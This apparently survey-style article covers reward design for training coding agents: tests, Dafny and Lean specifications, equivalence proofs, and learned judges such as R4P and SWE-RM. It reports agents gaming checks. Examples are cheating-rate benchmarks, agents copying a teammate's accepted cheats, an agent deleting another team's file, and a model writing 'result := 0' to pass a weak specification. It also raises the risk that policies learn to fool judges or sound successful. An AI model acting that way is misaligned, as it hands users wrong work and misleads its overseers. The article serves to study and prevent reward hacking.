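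Another approach is to design tasks that make cheating detectable. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models tests that contradict the task description. An honest solution fails these tests, so a pass is evidence of a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in ordinary terminal tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses one. Neither design needs a judge to guess what an agent was doing, but each can count only the kinds of cheating that its tasks make detectable.

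The largest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% and that the models with the seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

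Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than passing tests dishonestly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was using. The cheating rates therefore describe how agents behave in general and can't show which training rewards produced the behaviour.

How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what they see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can read it afterwards.

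Most published counts of cheating are best treated as minimums. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case that its review tool found in past evaluations, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

### Defences and their limits

*Hidden tests* keep the agent from writing a patch that handles only the cases it can see. But hiding weak tests doesn't help, since an incomplete patch can pass them by luck.

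*Separate grading environments* protect the tests. Reflection takes only the submitted patch from the agent's environment and tests it in another, so changes the agent made to its own environment can't directly affect the grade. Some of Reflection's terminal tasks first used one environment for both the agent's work and the grading, but the company separated them because the shared version was too easy to cheat.

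*Removing leaked solutions* means deleting later commits and any other copy of the reference that an agent could find. After Reflection removes a feature to create a task, it rebuilds derived files, scans for surviving code and has adversarial agents search for anything the scan missed. Leaks have affected evaluations as well as training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied fixes from commit histories. But cleaning a repository can't remove solutions a model memorized during pretraining.

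The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes checks on whether tests correctly grade programs other than the reference. These address the main weakness of the two trial runs, which involve only the faulty program and the developer's fix. One judge looks for reasonable readings of the task that the tests reject and, where practical, writes a working alternative to prove it. Another lists the task's requirements before seeing the hidden tests, then tries to write an incomplete solution that passes. Reflection discards tasks that fail these checks. During training, a further judge examines passing patches, and any it identifies as hacks earn no reward. Reflection doesn't report how much each check contributes.

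### The cost compared with similarity scores

Running tests takes far more computing infrastructure than comparing text. DeepSWE's training used 64 H100 graphics processors for six days, or about 9,200 processor-hours, and ran 512 containers at once. When experiments ran in parallel, the number of containers grew into the thousands, which crashed the software that managed them. With the five-minute limit on each patch, testing a batch of 512 patches could take up to 43 container-hours.

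A similarity reward would still require most of those computing resources, because the processors spend much of their time generating rollouts and updating the model, and agents need containers under either reward. For small hardware designs, running the code can take less time than analysing its structure. In *QiMeng-SALV*, simulation took 0.039 seconds per design, while parsing the syntax tree, which a structural reward also requires, took 0.096 seconds.

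Checking the tasks is harder to avoid. OpenAI needed five or six engineers per problem, and Reflection's second review alone makes nine model calls per task. But a trainer checks each task once, not once per rollout, and DeepSWE needed only 4,500 tasks. The trainer can also repair or drop a faulty test, whereas a similarity formula makes the same kind of error on every task. When a project already has a working environment and tests, a similarity reward saves too little work to justify its errors. It saves much more when the code would take weeks of setup to run, and a trainer may then have to choose between comparing patches and using a judge.

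## Formal specifications and proofs as the reward

Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every valid input, so a wrong program can't pass by luck. But the proof only shows that the program meets its formal specification, which someone has to write. If the specification leaves out something the user wants, the verifier will reward programs that don't do it.

### What a verifier proves

Dafny, a programming language that Microsoft Research introduced in 2010, has a built-in verifier. A *precondition*, written after the word `requires`, states which inputs are valid. A *postcondition*, written after `ensures`, states what must be true of the output. This specification describes a method that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

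```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a
  ensures m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
```

The result must be at least `a`, at least `b`, and equal to one of them. There is no precondition because any two whole numbers are valid inputs.

Suppose a program returns `a` if `a > b` and `b` otherwise. The verifier treats `a` and `b` as unknowns and checks each branch. In the branch where `a > b`, the result is `a`, so the verifier has to show that `a` is at least `a`, is at least `b`, and equals one of the two. All three follow, and the other branch works the same way. If the comparison is reversed, the verifier has to show that `a` is at least `b` when `a` is less than `b`, so the proof fails. The similarity scores ranked that wrong program above a correct one, but it gets no reward from a verifier.

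Dafny turns these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Loops also need a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. For a loop that finds the largest number in a list, one invariant is that the result so far is at least as large as every number already examined. The model has to write the invariants itself, and the proof fails if they are too weak. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) note in *Re:Form* that the solver sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification but never accepts an invalid one. So a verifier can produce false negatives, but any false positives come from the specification.

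### When a specification leaves something out

Without the last clause of the example, the result only has to be at least `a` and at least `b`, so 100 would be a valid answer for the inputs 2 and 3.

The text has hardly changed, so SequenceMatcher gives the weakened specification 0.86 against the original, with the method's first line included. A specification with the single clause `ensures m == if a > b then a else b` means exactly the same as the original but scores only 0.69. Rewarding specifications for resembling a reference therefore has the same fault as rewarding code for it. The problem also occurs in mathematics. According to *SemantEq* (2026), valid rephrasings of a formal statement get lower BLEU scores, and earlier research found that BLEU didn't track experts' judgments of accuracy.

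Verification doesn't catch the missing clause either, because a correct program satisfies the weak specification as well as the full one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a specification that a language model wrote for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The specification passed verification, even though its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter and allowed any result for all other characters. Its precondition also ruled out valid inputs such as "+".

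*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) names these cases. A specification is *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it allows more than one output for some valid input. It is *vacuous* if no input is valid. A specification with the precondition `requires false` is vacuous, and any program satisfies it because there is no valid input to check.

### Comparing what specifications imply

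In Re:Form, released in July 2025, Yan and colleagues trained a model to add specifications to working Dafny programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications. When the reward depended only on syntax and verification, the model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones. For a program that finds a princess in a grid, the reference specification guaranteed that the returned position contains the princess. The trained model's specification guaranteed only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the grid's size.

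They then added a reward for matching or exceeding the reference in logical strength. Let $P$ be a precondition and $Q$ a postcondition. The verifier has to prove two implications:

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

The left one means that the new specification accepts every input the reference accepts. The right one means that, on those inputs, the new postcondition guarantees everything the reference guarantees. In the example, `m == if a > b then a else b` implies all three reference clauses, so it passes. The version without the last clause doesn't rule out 100, so it fails. The check ignores wording and the order of clauses. A model also can't earn the reward by overstating what the program guarantees, because the program still has to satisfy the specification the model writes.

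The table shows results on 512 held-out programs for the smallest and largest models, with one attempt per program.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Worked examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | With implication reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Worked examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
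| 14 billion | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | With implication reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward alone, the tiny model passed the verifier as often as a model 28 times its size, but its specifications were as strong as the reference at little more than half the larger model's rate. The verification rate therefore hardly measured ability any more. The implication reward lowered that rate but produced many more useful specifications.

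The gains carried over to harder programs that combine several functions, but success rates were low. The 14-billion-parameter model's specifications were at least as strong as the reference for 7.7% of these programs, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

### Testing what a specification rejects

A model earns the full implication reward once it matches the reference and gains nothing by improving on it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the specification directly. It runs the program on an input, records the output, then replaces that output with a wrong one. A good specification should reject the input paired with the wrong output.

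The main example is a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3. For an empty list, the wrong output is 99. Suppose a model's specification covers only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100, and it accepts 99 because it doesn't constrain the result for an empty list.

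The reward has four parts:

$$r = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs tried}}$$

The first three amounts are for producing readable code, compiling and passing verification, in that order. Failing a stage forfeits its amount and all later ones. The weak specification rejects one output in four and scores 0.625. Requiring the result to be in the list and dropping the restriction to non-empty lists raises the score to 0.875. Adding a clause about empty lists raises it to 1.

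An answer scores zero if it changes the program, tells the verifier to assume something without proof, or gives a trivial specification such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without this rule, `ensures true` would score 0.50 for passing verification, while a precise specification that Dafny failed to prove would score only 0.20. GRPO would then push the model towards trivial specifications. A clause such as `m >= -1` is almost as uninformative, but it is not literally trivial, so it would probably still score 0.50.

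Huang and colleagues trained models on about 4,400 programs and tested them on 232 longer ones. They also trained models with their own version of Re:Form's implication reward. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with eight attempts per program.

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
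| Implication reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

SpecRL's lead in rejecting wrong outputs is expected because its reward measures exactly that. Its lead in the last column is more persuasive because training with the implication reward directly targets that criterion. But the differences are small. SpecRL verified 39 programs, compared with 33 for the implication reward, and the counts in the last column are 21 and 18.

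One SpecRL example shows why a graded reward can help. A method searches a list for an item by name and reports whether it found one. The reference specification required only that a report of "found" be true, so it allowed the method to miss an item that was there. This specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained on the implication reward added a condition about the first item in the list. That made its specification stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, although it rejected only five of the eight. SpecRL's model wrote a specification that covered every position in the list and rejected all eight.

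The tests work only in combination with the verifier, because a specification can reject every wrong output by rejecting the right ones too. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage from the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

### Starting from the task description

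Re:Form and SpecRL both judge a specification against an existing program. If the program has a bug, the best-scoring specification will describe the bug. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the model a description of the task and some test cases, but not the program. The model writes its specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Correct outputs for the tests come from a separate reference solution.

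A computer often can't run a condition as it is naturally stated. For example, "No number in the list is larger" states a property of the list but gives no procedure for checking it. The model therefore also produces an executable version of the postcondition, which can accept or reject a given output. A proof that the two versions agree on every valid input lets the trainer test the readable version by running the executable one.

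After training on worked examples, a 27-billion-parameter model wrote acceptable specifications on the first attempt for 18.7% of 300 held-out problems. An acceptable specification had to pass the tests and satisfy language-model judges. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 65.7%. Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model tested, reached 57.7%.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues designed the reward to discourage several exploits. Hard-coding the test answers earns nothing, and neither does returning a faulty specification unchanged when the task is to repair it. A specification that only restates an algorithm earns 0.1, less than the 0.2 for one that fails its tests. They chose that order after replaying training runs. A reward of 0.3 for restating the algorithm would have given it a positive advantage in groups where no attempt succeeded.

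### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A trainer with a reference implementation can also use it as the specification. The model then has to write a new program and prove that it gives the same output as the reference for every input. This rewards functional equivalence itself. No algorithm can decide whether any two given programs are equivalent, but a computer can check a proof that two particular programs are.

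In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), Ye, Ghai and colleagues asked AI agents to make Lean functions faster and supply such proofs. The agents succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. In one case, the reference found the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying every combination of taking and skipping numbers. The agent replaced this with a table of partial results. The two programs share little structure, so a similarity reward would have given the better one a lower score.

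The researchers also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. The agents then produced 92 faster functions with proofs, and these functions sped up 47 of 51 typical uses of the applications. The average speedup across those uses was only about 12%, because a faster function helps little if the application spends most of its time elsewhere.

This measure would make an appealing reward because the proof settles correctness and speed can keep improving, though Ye and colleagues didn't train a model on it. Tests are a weaker basis for the same task. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one test-based system had accepted.

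Proving equivalence is most practical when the existing program already does what the user wants, as in optimisation, restructuring or translation. It suits bug fixes less well, because the faulty program can't serve as the reference and the developer's corrected version may behave in ways nobody asked for. For example, a proof that `max(a, b)` equals a conditional expression that picks the larger value would fail for floating-point inputs because of NaN, although most users would accept either program.

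Equality is often too strict for floating-point calculations, since a faster method may round differently. Ye and colleagues also left out functions that read files, use a network or call code in other languages, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. For the translated applications, each proof compares the new function with the Lean translation, and only tests check that the translation matches the original software.

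Failing to find a proof that two programs are equivalent doesn't show that they differ. *Fyan* (2026) describes an equivalence checker for mathematical statements that accepts a reference statement when comparing it with itself. But if someone renames a separately declared structure in an otherwise identical copy, the checker may report that it found no proof. A reward based on such a checker could again penalise a model for its choice of names.

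Fully automatic checkers need no proof from the model, but they handle fewer programs. *Alive2* works on the intermediate code that many compilers produce. It checks that, for every input on which the original code is defined, the new code gives the same result and introduces no undefined behaviour (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, 2026). Alive2 follows loops only for a limited number of passes, and Ye and colleagues report that it accepted 38.2% of the test programs from one language-model optimiser. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) used Alive2 to check another such optimiser, which tried again when a rewrite failed. The system consistently produced correct rewrites but didn't outperform Wyvern, a conventional optimiser.

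### Training on weak specifications

When a person or a benchmark supplies the specification, the model only has to write a program that satisfies it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, shows what can happen when that specification is weak.

Tan started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The tasks were programming problems with Dafny specifications from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), where "vericoding" means writing code together with a proof that it is correct. There were 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. For each task, the model received a description, a specification and an empty method to fill in. It wrote eight programs per task, and a version of GRPO compared their rewards:

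$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program builds and verifies} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it only builds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program also got 0 if it changed the specification or switched off the verifier.

The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500, it had fallen to 0.539, although the training reward had reached 0.752. The thesis's abstract presents the first two figures as percentages of "verified reward", but they include partial credit for programs that build and fail verification. The share of programs that verified at step 430 was therefore between about 53%, if every program that failed verification still built, and 58%, if none of them did.

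The weak specifications are a bigger problem. Tan examined the model's answers to five validation tasks throughout training and found that they became shorter and more alike. In a task about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the answer must not be negative. The model learned to write a single line, `result := 0`, which passed verification.

A specification like this can also discourage real attempts at the problem. Suppose two of eight programs just return 0 and verify, earning a reward of 1 each. The other six attempt the algorithm and build, but lack the loop invariants that Dafny needs, so they earn 0.1 each. GRPO then gives each of the first two an advantage of 1.7 and each of the other six −0.6. Because the shortest program is usually the easiest to prove, a weak specification favours trivial programs over ones that almost solve the problem.

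Tan gives another, less convincing example of what the thesis calls "specification hacking". The task was to calculate the remaining area of a farm after some of the land is taken away. The specification included a function with the formula `a * b - a - b + 1` and required the result to equal that function's value. The model's program called the function and returned the answer.

If the formula is right, that program is correct for every valid input. Most programmers would call an existing function instead of writing the formula again, and a user would have no reason to complain. But the task fails as an exercise, because the model gets credit without working anything out. Tan calls this kind of fault *specification leakage*, and it is a good reason to leave the task out of training. In the cowbell case, by contrast, the user gets a wrong answer.

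A trainer could mark the helper as *ghost* code, which Dafny uses in proofs but never runs, so the program could no longer call it. But the model could still copy the formula, and for a task this simple the clearest specification may be the calculation itself.

Tan examined only five tasks, so the thesis can't show how much of the 0.581 came from weak or leaky specifications. The benchmark's own quality checks wouldn't show this either, because they detect problems such as placeholders, unfinished definitions and near-duplicates, not postconditions that are too weak.

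### Training after filtering

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution the specification leaked and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, 919 of them for training. On the new held-out tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's mean reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The lower scores don't measure how much the model had been exploiting weak specifications, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan had changed the answer format.

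The last experiment allowed up to four attempts per task. Before each retry, the model received Dafny's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Changing the specification or bypassing verification carried a penalty of 0.5.

This multi-turn training raised the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model verified within four attempts from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract reports the improvement in verified pass rate as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's mean reward on one attempt, which includes credit for programs that only build.

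That is still a large improvement, but part of it came from learning the answer format, as with SWE-RL. Badly formatted answers fell from about 70% of validation attempts to 1–2%, and the share of programs that built rose from 5% to about 67%. There is little evidence that the model learned to use the error messages. In a sample of training runs, 242 of the 256 successes came on the first attempt. When the first attempt failed, a later one succeeded in only 14 of 558 runs, and in more than half of those runs the model's edits shrank to almost nothing.

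### Who checks the specification

Tan's filter relied on a language model's judgement of each specification. Silva and colleagues built a stricter check that produces evidence anyone can rerun. To show that a specification is weak, their tool alters the original program, keeps an altered version that still verifies, and finds an input on which the two programs give different outputs. To show that a specification is strong, it calls the method twice on the same input and has Dafny try to prove, from the specification alone, that the two results are equal. This proof is possible for the three-clause specification of the larger number, but not if the last clause is removed, because the results could then be 3 and 100.

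They applied this to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks and found 3,323 weak specifications, or 85%. The benchmarks' own labels were wrong for 16.3% of the methods. In one part of VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the specifications labelled "strong" were weak. One method had the same fault as the cowbell example, which came from a different benchmark. The method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition required only a non-negative answer, so a program that returned 0 passed verification, although the right answer for one input was 462.

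These figures somewhat overstate the number of faulty specifications. If a task asks for any position at which a word occurs, a faithful specification should allow several answers, yet this definition counts it as weak. A strong specification can also be wrong. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, a specification that requires the result to equal `a + b` allows exactly one output but describes the wrong function.

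Other studies check whether generated specifications match what the user asked for, and the results depend heavily on the task and the safeguards. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), between 66.7% and 81.1% of model-written specifications were sound for all possible inputs, and passing the tests didn't guarantee soundness. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of tasks on an easier set of tests but only 58% after the researchers added tests based on Codeforces "hacks", cases that contestants devise to break each other's programs. When the same model judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

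The best result comes from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026). Its system generated specifications for 110 Dafny programs and used test cases to catch errors and prompt new attempts. Of the final preconditions and postconditions, 96.4% were logically equivalent to an expert's. The tests mattered because some earlier attempts had passed verification with the wrong postcondition.

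Models are much worse at writing faithful specifications when the program they are given is faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a task description and a C program without saying whether the program worked. A faulty program should fail verification against a specification that follows the description. For 903 faulty programs, each model wrote a specification that the researchers could confirm as faithful only about a quarter of the time. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications and had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

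The faulty program passed verification in 33 to 83 cases, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the specification had copied the bug rather than just omitted a requirement. A trainer who asks one model to write both the program and its specification runs the same risk, because a single misunderstanding can put the same error in both.

Proof doesn't remove that risk. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had an expert review the 300 problems they set aside for testing. In nine of them, both versions of the postcondition encoded the same misreading of the task, so the proof that they agreed was valid but the specification was wrong. Reviewers also examined 100 of the trained models' specifications that had passed every automatic check, and confirmed 90.

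Writing specifications by hand is slow. Yan and colleagues cite a case in which two computer scientists took about 220 hours to write them for 50 beginner-level programs. Checking a specification should take less time than writing one, and automatic tools can first remove those that allow obviously wrong answers. A person can then check whether the remaining specifications match what the user wanted.

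## Learned judges and combined rewards

Most code changes come without tests or specifications. In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) filtered pull requests from popular Python projects on GitHub for quality. Only 28% of the roughly 365,000 that remained came with tests. When a change has no tests, a trainer can ask a model to judge whether the patch works. When tests exist but the policy rarely passes them, the trainer can combine the test result with a judge's score or with similarity to the reference.

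### A judge that compares patches

Xu and colleagues built R4P, a judge that takes an issue and four candidate patches and lists those it predicts will resolve the issue. Unlike Nemotron-Cascade's judge, R4P does not receive the developer's patch as a reference. It also receives no tests or other code from the repository.

R4P started as a general coding model with 32 billion parameters. To train it, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write six patches for each of 2,438 issues that had tests, and used the test results to label each patch correct or incorrect. They then trained R4P with GRPO, rewarding it for the share of correct verdicts in each group, so three right out of four earned 0.75. The method therefore needs tests only to train the judge, but any faulty tests at that stage will train it to give wrong verdicts.

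The patches come in groups because models that judge one patch at a time accept too many wrong ones, and training a judge that way was also unstable. A group provides context that a single patch lacks. For example, if one patch reads a value directly and another supplies a default in case the value is missing, the difference suggests that the first patch might crash.

Xu and colleagues tested R4P on 1,340 patches from four agents, about half of them correct. It judged 72.2% of the patches correctly, compared with 71.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much more general models from 2025. When the patches were grouped in fours, R4P judged all four correctly in 41.8% of groups, compared with 36.4% for o3.

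Rad and colleagues' condition for learning was that the reward must accept a larger share of correct programs than of wrong ones. If exactly half the patches were correct, 72.2% accuracy gives a difference of 0.44 between the two shares, so training with the judge as a reward should help.

With R4P as the only source of reward, a 32-billion-parameter agent called Mini-SE went from about 16% to 26.2% on SWE-bench Verified in 300 training steps. DeepSWE gained 19 points from test rewards on a similar number of tasks, but its agent could run code while it worked and Mini-SE could only search and edit, so the difference isn't all due to the reward. R4P took less than a second per patch, while running the tests took about 50 seconds on average.

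### Judges that select equally well but train differently

*SWE-RM*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a judge that reads an agent's whole run, including its commands and their output. The judge outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the run resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers.

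The usual way to evaluate such a judge is to have it pick one of many runs and measure how often the chosen run succeeds. The team compared two early judges that did almost equally well on this test, improving the agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the judges were used as rewards, training with judge A improved the policy steadily, while training with judge B became unstable and collapsed.

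Two other measurements separated them:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing the best run | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |

*AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen working run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Calibration error* measures how far the scores are from the actual success rates. If only 60% of the runs that score 0.9 work, the judge is badly calibrated.

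A judge can pick a working run and still give a poor training signal. Suppose it scores two working runs 0.9 and 0.2, and two failing runs 0.7 and 0.6. The top-scoring run works, so the judge passes the selection test. But GRPO uses all four scores, so the working run that scored 0.2 gets an advantage of −1.6, while the failing run that scored 0.7 gets 0.4.

The experiment can't separate the effect of AUC from that of calibration, because judge B was worse on both. Under GRPO, some kinds of miscalibration should be harmless. For example, if every score in a group is 0.2 too high, subtracting the group mean removes the error. Errors that differ between runs of the same task are harmful, but a single calibration figure doesn't distinguish them from a uniform shift.

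Selection improved little beyond 25,000 labelled runs, but calibration kept improving with more data. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 runs to 0.067 with 100,000. A team that looked only at selection might stop collecting data too early.

### Combining a judge with tests

The final SWE-RM judge has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. If $s$ is its score, between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

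$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests show that the issue is resolved} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A failing run can earn at most 1 and a passing run at least 1, so the judge can't rank a failing run above a passing one. It can still rank runs within a group where all pass or all fail.

Training with this reward brought the policy to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Three points is 15 issues out of 500, or about one standard error if the two results were independent, which is weak evidence by itself. The results on four other benchmarks make it more convincing:

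| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Badly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combination scores best on all four. The judge alone does about as well as the tests alone, a strong result for a reward that runs no code, though the judge had learned from test results. The judge in the last row was about as good at selection, but the agent trained with it solved roughly half as many Terminal Bench tasks as the others.

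### How a policy can game a judge

A learned judge is also a proxy, and Gao and colleagues' curves for learned rewards rose and then fell. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a policy can exploit outputs that a reward model scores confidently but wrongly. It also warns that every term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

R4P is less accurate on patches that change very few lines, because they offer little to compare. Xu and colleagues advise against rewarding extremely short patches. This prevents a policy from exploiting that weakness, but the policy could learn to add unnecessary lines to a correct one-line fix.

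R4P's verdicts are also consistent. When Xu and colleagues repeated each judgement 32 times, 88.8% of patches got the same verdict every time. Consistency makes training reproducible, but it also means R4P tends to repeat its errors, so the policy can learn to exploit them.

A judge that reads the whole run, as SWE-RM's does, can detect an agent tampering with tests. It also reads the agent's account of its work, so a policy trained with it might learn to sound successful. R4P does not take that account as input.

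Neither paper documents a policy learning to fool its judge, so these remain risks. The collapse under judge B shows that bad scores can ruin training, but not that the policy learned to exploit the judge. Mini-SE's test results rose with its reward for all 300 steps. Longer training could still go wrong because R4P's parameters stay fixed while the policy changes. Xu and colleagues propose periodically recalibrating R4P on issues with reliable tests, much as the Qwen Team kept updating its monitor.

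### How much weight similarity can have

A trainer with a reference and some tests might simply add the two scores. Let $T$ be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, let $s$ be the similarity to the reference, and let $w$ be the weight on the tests:

$$R = wT + (1 - w)s$$

In the running example, `return a if a < b else b` is wrong and has a SequenceMatcher score of 0.96, while `return max(a, b)` is correct and scores 0.55. If the tests catch the bug, the correct program gets the higher reward when

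$$w + 0.55(1 - w) > 0.96(1 - w)$$

This requires $w > 0.41/1.41$, or about 0.29. With CodeBLEU's tree match, the wrong program scores 1 and the correct one 0, so $w$ must exceed $1 - w$, which means the tests need more than half the weight. In general, if the wrong program leads by $d$ in similarity, $w$ must exceed $d/(1 + d)$. Since $d$ can't be greater than 1, any weight above 0.5 is enough if a pass/fail test grades both programs correctly.

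Ranking the correct program higher isn't always enough for GRPO to reinforce it. In a group containing the reference and both of these programs, with $w$ at 0.3, the rewards are 1.00 for the reference, 0.685 for `max(a, b)` and 0.672 for the bug. The advantages are 1.4, −0.7 and −0.7, so training suppresses the correct rewrite almost as strongly as the bug. `max(a, b)` gets a positive advantage in this group only if $w$ is above 0.46.

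Partial credit raises the threshold further. If $T$ is the share of tests passed and the wrong program fails only one test in ten, a similarity lead of 0.41 ranks it above the correct program unless $w$ is above 0.80. With a lead of 1, the threshold is 0.91. PPOCoder and DHRCL both used sums that allow such reversals.

Partial credit can cause trouble even without a similarity term. In preliminary studies, *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to revise programs over several turns, used the share of tests passed as a continuous reward. Models learned to keep writing partly correct programs, and the researchers then switched to a staged reward.

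### Counting similarity only after the tests pass

*Gating* avoids the choice of a safe weight. The reward is zero unless the tests pass, and only then does similarity add anything:

$$R = T(1 + \lambda s)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the similarity bonus. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the reference scores 1.10, `max(a, b)` scores 1.055 and the buggy program scores 0. GRPO gives them advantages of 0.8, 0.7 and −1.4, so training reinforces both correct programs. As long as the tests are right, no wrong program can score higher than a correct one.

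Gating still favours the reference's style when every program in a group passes. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 doesn't help in that case, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so a small bonus has only a small effect.

The other drawback of gating is that a group with no passing program gets all zeros and so provides no learning signal. This is exactly the situation where trainers hope similarity will help. CWM did the reverse and used similarity only for patches that failed, so resembling the developer's patch did not affect the reward for correct ones.

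Gating makes more sense for a quality that users want in addition to correctness. Masud and colleagues give the example of Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works. A trainer who uses similarity as the gated bonus should have a reason to want the reference's style.

### When an added reward is provably safe

Trainers often call an added score *reward shaping*, meaning extra reward that guides learning without changing the goal. A well-known theorem gives conditions under which extra reward leaves the goal unchanged, and a similarity bonus usually doesn't meet them.

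In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a classic failure involving a simulated bicycle. Researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it faced the right way.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to prevent this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add the following reward for each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

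$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. Moving to a better state earns a bonus and moving back incurs an equal penalty, so riding in circles gains nothing. They also proved that any other addition, except one that only rescales the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

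Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when a task ends, as writing a program does. Over $N$ steps, nearly all the added terms cancel. If $U$ is the original total reward, the new total is

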